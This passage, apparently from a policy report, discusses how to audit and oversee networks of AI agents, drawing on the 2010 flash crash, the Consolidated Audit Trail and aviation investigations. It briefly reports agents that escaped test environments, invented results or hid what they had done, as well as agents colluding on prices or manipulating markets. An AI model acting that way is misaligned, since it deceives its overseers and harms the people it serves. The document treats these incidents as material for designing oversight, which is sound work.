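Each company adds the three shares it holds and publishes the result. For instance, A adds 45, 31 and 58 to get 134, and publishes 34. The three published numbers add up to 124, which becomes 24, the correct total. Nobody can learn a company's number from a single share, because the company chose the shares at random. However, if A and B work together, they can subtract their own numbers from 24 to learn C's. The clock must have more positions than the largest possible total, so a real system would use far more than 100. Employers in Boston have used this kind of computation to measure the pay gap between men and women across companies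 without disclosing their payrolls.

A zero-knowledge proof lets a company prove a statement about its records without revealing them. The Irish payment service could publish a hash that fixes the contents of its log, then prove that no charge in the log exceeded the limit recorded beside it. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the payments. But if the American agent had passed on a limit of €2,000, the proof would be valid even though the German company had paid too much. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the limit in the Irish log with the one in the German record.

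| Method | What the auditor learns | Main cost | How false data gets through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection on site | Whatever the company and the host state allow the inspector to read | Travel, staff time and permission | The company shows an edited set of records |
| Local queries | A total from each company | A common data format, and a review of each query | The company runs the query on edited records |
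| Secure multiparty computation | Only the agreed result | Cheap for sums, but heavy network traffic for complex questions | A company enters a false number |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Whether the statement is true of the fixed records | Often thousands of times the computing needed for the check itself | The company fixes a false log and proves a true statement about it |

None of these methods can detect false inputs by itself. If B enters 0 instead of 7, the published numbers add up to 17 and every step of the calculation is still correct. A tamper-evident log would not help if B's records were false from the start.

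The auditor can make lying harder by asking two companies about the same events. If the American service reports that it sent 40 payment instructions in a month and the Irish company reports that it received 43, a secure computation can show that the figures differ without disclosing either one. Someone with access to both sets of records then has to find the three missing instructions. This check would not detect the omission if both companies left out the same three instructions, because their figures would match.

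## Proposals for overseeing networks that no single body controls

Financial regulators have decades of experience with programs that belong to different firms and react to one another. They can also demand records from every firm on an exchange, a power that no authority has over the four companies in the booking. Even so, American regulators needed almost five months to explain a crash that lasted less than half an hour, and the shared record of trading that they ordered afterwards took 12 years to complete.

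### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) published preliminary findings on 18 May and a full account on 30 September. They concentrated on E-mini futures, contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index. About 250 firms traded them between 2 pm and 3 pm, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe*.

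At 2.32 pm, a fund manager's program began selling 75,000 of the contracts, worth over $4 billion. It sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, were among the first buyers. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that they built up a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 between 2.41 and 2.44 pm.

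These programs also traded heavily with one another, which raised the volume and made the fund manager's program sell faster. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, the program would try to sell 900 in the next. If traders passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 40,000, it would try to sell 3,600, even though no new investors had appeared. At 2.45 pm the futures exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

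WatersTechnology reports that the regulators said the large sale was the trigger. Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, stressed in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was no single culprit. Investors were already nervous about Europe, buyers were scarce, and traders who profit from price gaps between markets spread the shock to other venues. The two accounts are compatible, because a sale of that size might have done little harm on a calmer day. As in the pricing experiments with AI agents, a program could follow its instructions exactly and still contribute to a result nobody wanted.

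### A trader in west London

The 2010 account did not mention Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-mini futures from his parents' house in west London. American prosecutors charged him in 2015 with manipulating the market, including on the day of the crash. He used a program to place large sell orders and cancel them before anyone could accept them, a practice called spoofing. The orders made other traders expect prices to fall. A record of completed trades cannot reveal spoofing, because the misleading orders never become trades.

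British police arrested Sarao at the request of the United States, and a British court approved his extradition. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016, and a judge sentenced him to a year of home confinement in 2020. The case shows that a state can prosecute a trader abroad if it suspects a crime and has an extradition treaty, but that the process can take several years.

Prosecutors said that the trader Navinder Sarao's orders had contributed to the 2010 flash crash, but economists who later studied the order data doubted that they had much effect. An auditor with good records of an AI network could face the same kind of dispute, since records show what each participant did but not what would have happened if one of them had not taken part.

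### The Consolidated Audit Trail

Before the crash, American regulators pieced together trading records from many sources. For decades they sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper, which they replaced with an electronic version in the late 1980s. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes combining the sources as slow and prone to error. Records from two sources can be linked only if they share "key fields", such as an order number, and some records had no such fields in common.

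In 2012, the SEC therefore required the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It tracks each order in shares or listed options from its origin, recording whether the order is transferred to another trading venue, changed, cancelled or executed. The SEC approved the detailed plan in 2016, and the exchanges declared the system complete in July 2024.

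The SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The first budget for 2025 was over $248 million, and the budget for 2026, after cuts, is about $156 million. Much of the increase came from growth in trading. The 2016 plan forecast 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If records and events are roughly comparable, the cost per million was about $1.61, compared with an expected $3.82. Designers of a shared record for AI agents could also underestimate volume, because agents can multiply their messages at almost no cost.

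The system also drew objections over privacy and funding. In February 2026, a letter from the House Financial Services Committee (2026) repeated long-standing concerns in Congress about personal data, cybersecurity and funding. The SEC had by then removed customers' names, addresses and birth years from the system, so investigators must still use the older request system to identify a customer. Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that a federal court invalidated the funding plan in July 2025, after the trading firm Citadel Securities and an industry group sued.

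In November 2026, the SEC proposed to end the shared governance of the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) and run it itself with money from Congress, as Randall (2026) reports in *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, argues in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* that the present arrangement has led to insular decisions and cost overruns, though its members would also benefit if taxpayers took over the costs. In *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, SEC chairman Paul Atkins (2026) expected the transition to last until late 2027.

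The proposal would require most clocks to stay within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds, which is longer than many trading programs need to react, so investigators would still need the links between records to establish the order of events.

### Shared codes for firms and trades

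When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, regulators struggled to work out who had dealt with which of its many subsidiaries. The G20 governments then backed the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), a 20-character code for a company or other legal entity. Accredited organisations issue the codes under the supervision of a non-profit foundation, which publishes each holder's name, address and, where available, parent companies. More than two million entities have one.

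The Unique Transaction Identifier is a code that labels a single trade in derivatives (contracts whose value depends on another asset). It begins with the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI) of the party that generated it. In the EU, both sides of a trade report it with the same code so that regulators can match the two reports. In the early years many reports did not match, partly because the two sides had used different codes. The rules now specify who generates the code.

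In the booking example, an LEI could identify each of the four companies, and the label T-1 would work much like a transaction identifier. The LEI doesn't identify the particular agent or the employee who asked for the ticket.

### What carries over to AI agents

As in finance, auditors of AI agents need records of attempts and withdrawn requests as well as completed actions, and identifiers that every participant uses in the same way. American rules also require brokers to check their customers' orders before they reach an exchange, so an unlicensed trader has to go through a licensed firm. A payment service or an agent marketplace could similarly be responsible for the agents it admits.

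Other parts of the model fit networks of AI agents badly. An order on an exchange has fixed fields for the security, price and quantity, which software can compare at almost no cost. A request to an AI agent may be several pages of ordinary language, which is expensive to check, as METR found at OpenAI. Exchanges also have licensed members, whereas many agents meet on websites, as they did on DseWiki, where no exchange admits them or records what they do. The CAT covers the markets of a single country, whose regulator could order all the participants to contribute.

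Several organisations have proposed or started schemes for AI agents that resemble parts of this system.

| Scheme | Who would act | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entry rules for agent marketplaces | Platforms and payment networks | In use for some payments; broader versions are proposals |
| Shared incident databases | Non-profit bodies, governments and companies | Public databases exist; compulsory sharing between companies in a marketplace is a proposal |
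| Joint testing | National AI institutes | Pilots |
| Standing independent investigators | A public body | A proposal, with one-off inquiries as precedents |
| Circuit breakers | Exchanges, platforms and deployers | In use in stock markets and possible within one platform; a proposal across platforms |

### Rules as a condition of entry

An agent marketplace can refuse entry to companies that do not accept its rules. Reid and colleagues suggest that these rules should define terms like "delivery" and "authorise payment", set standards of conduct, require joint tests and specify who settles disputes. The operator would receive monitoring data from participants to add to its own records of their transactions. It could slow or suspend agents and hold purchases for a cooling-off period before they became final. In the booking case, a one-day period would have let the employee cancel the €1,900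 ticket the next morning.

Payment networks have put part of this into practice. Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia in January 2026 for some cards from two banks. The shop, its bank and the customer's bank can all tell that an agent made the purchase. This would help an auditor separate an agent's payments from a person's, but the payment record alone would not show whether the agent had followed its instructions.

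Reid and colleagues argue that rules must bind everyone, because a company that limits its own agents loses out to competitors that do not. They cite GovSim, a simulation in which language models shared resources such as a fishery. Given neutral instructions, the models quickly used up the resource in most rounds, although a sustainable strategy was available.

Small firms may find the tests and monitoring too expensive and leave the marketplace to large ones. Supporters can reply that a common rulebook also saves money. If 20 companies each made a separate deal with every other, they would need 190 agreements (20 × 19 ÷ 2), whereas each could accept one set of marketplace terms. The operator could also supply the monitoring software and set lighter duties for agents with low spending limits.

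The operator needs oversight too. If it earns a percentage of each sale, it profits when sellers' agents keep prices high, which gives it a reason not to look for collusion. An outside auditor with access to the operator's data could reduce this conflict of interest.

### Shared incident databases

Non-profit groups and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, already run public databases of AI incidents. These rely largely on news reports and other public accounts, so they miss much of what companies do not disclose. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR some of this missing information, along with access to their most capable internal models, for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, according to The Decoder. Several of the 44 incidents in the report involved agents that escaped from test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done. Participation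 was voluntary, so the report is closer to a pilot than to a permanent database.

Reid and colleagues propose that marketplaces require members to report incidents to one another. A faulty instruction can start at one company, pass through a second and cause visible damage only at a third, so each company may see only a minor oddity. Companies with no common authority would have to agree to share reports voluntarily.

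A central database could become a means of surveillance, because an agent's records may contain its users' emails, purchases and medical details. Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential aviation safety reports from pilots and others, and it removes identifying details before adding the reports to a database. The US aviation regulator usually waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. An AI database could partly address the surveillance risk by working the same way and storing descriptions of incidents instead of full transcripts. Without identities, however, investigators could not tell whether ten reports concerned ten agents or one. In the CAT, each customer has a code for this purpose, and the name stays with the broker.

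### Joint testing by national institutes

Government AI institutes from several countries and the EU formed an international network in November 2024. By July 2025 it had run three joint testing exercises. The third tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity risks. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test agents consistently across languages and countries. The network has no power to make a company submit an agent or to keep one off the market.

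Testing a network would require running agents from several owners in one environment over a long period, which no company can do well alone. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which one persuasive hostile agent lowered a group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. An institute could place such an agent among several companies' agents and measure the damage.

Even a good joint test cannot show that agents will never collude, though it can show that they are able to. Its results also go out of date. A booking agent may pass when it shares a marketplace with a handful of others, and fail six months later when dozens compete for the same seats.

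Competition between states is the hardest obstacle. A government may not want rivals to learn what its companies' models can do, or may fear that testing will slow those companies down. China was not a founding member of the network. The United States was, but its current administration described its predecessor's AI requirements as barriers to innovation, according to the International Bar Association's *Artificial intelligence*. Supporters can reply that institutes could run the same test at home and exchange only methods and results. States also have a selfish reason to take part, because a foreign agent can harm their companies. This reply is more convincing for fraud and accidents than for hacking skills, which governments may want for themselves.

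### Investigators on the aviation model

METR has called for independent investigations of serious incidents, but not for a permanent public body to carry them out. Such a body could resemble the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates aviation accidents and recommends changes. It can demand evidence, but it cannot fine an airline or ground its aircraft, and American law bars the use of the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. These limits make it easier for companies to cooperate.

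International rules also settle who takes part in investigating an air accident that concerns several countries. The country where it happened leads the inquiry. The countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based, can each send a representative. For AI agents, the victim's country could lead, and the countries of the deployer and the model's provider could take part. But a plane crash usually has one site, whereas the booking error may have happened in Germany or the United States, the charge in Ireland and the loss in Germany. A treaty would need a rule for choosing which of these countries leads.

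Investigators would also need records to examine. Airliners must carry flight recorders, but most AI agents don't have to keep any comparable record. After the attack on Hugging Face, investigators were fortunate that most of the records had survived.

No country is known to have set up a body of this kind for AI agents. The closest British proposal comes from Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which called in 2026 for a single independent AI oversight body established by law. The committee was responding to problems such as deepfakes and the misuse of biometric data, so the body's job would be much wider than investigating accidents.

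Critics can object that one body with access to every company's models and records would hold too much power. Supporters can answer that an AI board could be limited to investigating, as the NTSB is, with no power to regulate or punish. Even with that limit, someone could steal the secrets the board collects.

Expertise is a more immediate difficulty. Fiona Phillips, who leads an AI and cybersecurity practice at the law firm Marks & Clerk, told the International Bar Association that public institutions lack the developers' technical knowledge. The NTSB has the same problem with new aircraft, so it brings in the manufacturer's engineers to help establish the facts but excludes them from the final analysis. METR's inquiry depended on OpenAI's staff in a similar way, but OpenAI also set the scope and could remove non-public material. A board with legal powers would set the scope itself and decide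 whether to remove such material.

### Circuit breakers

After the flash crash, American regulators introduced trading pauses for individual shares and tightened the rules for halting the whole market. Trading now stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day.

Central bankers worry that AI agents could make such events more frequent. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms using similar models might take similar positions and amplify a shock. It added that a model could learn that market stress is profitable and act to cause more of it. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said in February 2025 that agents told to maximise profit might converge on coordinated market manipulation. These scenarios were hypothetical, though the experiments with pricing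 agents make Barr's more plausible.

Reid and colleagues give an example outside finance, in which shopping agents all switch at once to the cheapest insurer or energy supplier. Suppose two insurers each charge €10 plus 10 cents for every 1 per cent of shoppers they have, and insurer A starts with 60 per cent. If every agent moves to whichever insurer was cheaper in the last round, prices swing between €10 and €20. Letting only a tenth of the more expensive insurer's customers leave in each round makes the swings much smaller.

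| Round | No limit: A / B | With the limit: A / B |
|---|---|---|
| Start | €16.00 / €14.00 | €16.00 / €14.00 |
| 1 | €10.00 / €20.00 | €15.40 / €14.60 |
| 2 | €20.00 / €10.00 | €14.86 / €15.14 |
| 3 | €10.00 / €20.00 | €15.37 / €14.63 |

Reid and colleagues also suggest a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting transaction. In this model, making every agent wait an hour would slow the swings but not shrink them. The delay would give people time to step in, and delays of different lengths could also keep agents from all transacting at once.

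A badly chosen threshold can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a halt that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7 per cent fall. The markets closed early twice in four days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before the halt, and the authorities then suspended the system. For shared resources, such as computing capacity, Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the trigger secret so that agents cannot exploit it. If the trigger is secret, however, a company whose agents are suspended would find it hard to check whether the operator had treated it fairly.

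A deployer can cap its own agents' spending and actions, and a platform can pause the agents that use it. Neither can stop an agent that someone runs on their own computers with an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Proponents can reply that such an agent still needs other services for many tasks. Payment networks, marketplaces and cloud companies can refuse agents without a known principal, just as an exchange refuses orders that don't come through a member. Such refusals would restrict purchases and rented computing, but they would not have kept agents off DseWiki, which accepted edits from anyone.

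### Gaps that no present actor can close

Reid and colleagues identify several problems that neither a company nor a voluntary group of companies can solve. One is that no trusted body issues identities to agents. They compare this with HTTPS, the standard for encrypted connections to websites, where the non-profit service Let's Encrypt solved a similar problem by issuing certificates free and automatically. Nobody has the standing or the funding to do the same for agents. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult, because the issuer may not know everyone who relies on it. Credentials that expire quickly reduce this problem but are inconvenient for agents that run for months.

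Nobody can halt a failure that spreads through several platforms. Each operator can pause its own service, but operators have no forum for agreeing when to act together. An operator that pauses its service might also be liable for the business its customers lose. To monitor the whole network, companies could combine partial figures with the privacy-preserving methods used for cross-border audits, but someone would have to organise and pay for the work.

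The law leaves another gap when many reasonable actions add up to harm and no single one is decisive. An investigator could explain such a case completely and still find nobody for a victim to sue. Reid and colleagues let lawmakers decide whether this calls for new rules. They warn that shared infrastructure will be cheaper to build now than after large numbers of agents depend on something else.

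Governments could help to close the identity gap by following the example of the LEI. Many firms obtained a code only when regulators made it compulsory, and since 2018 EU rules have in effect barred investment firms from trading for a company that lacks one. A similar rule for agents could start with payments, where banks already check who their customers are. It would not cover agents that never buy anything, including those that used DseWiki and attacked Hugging Face.
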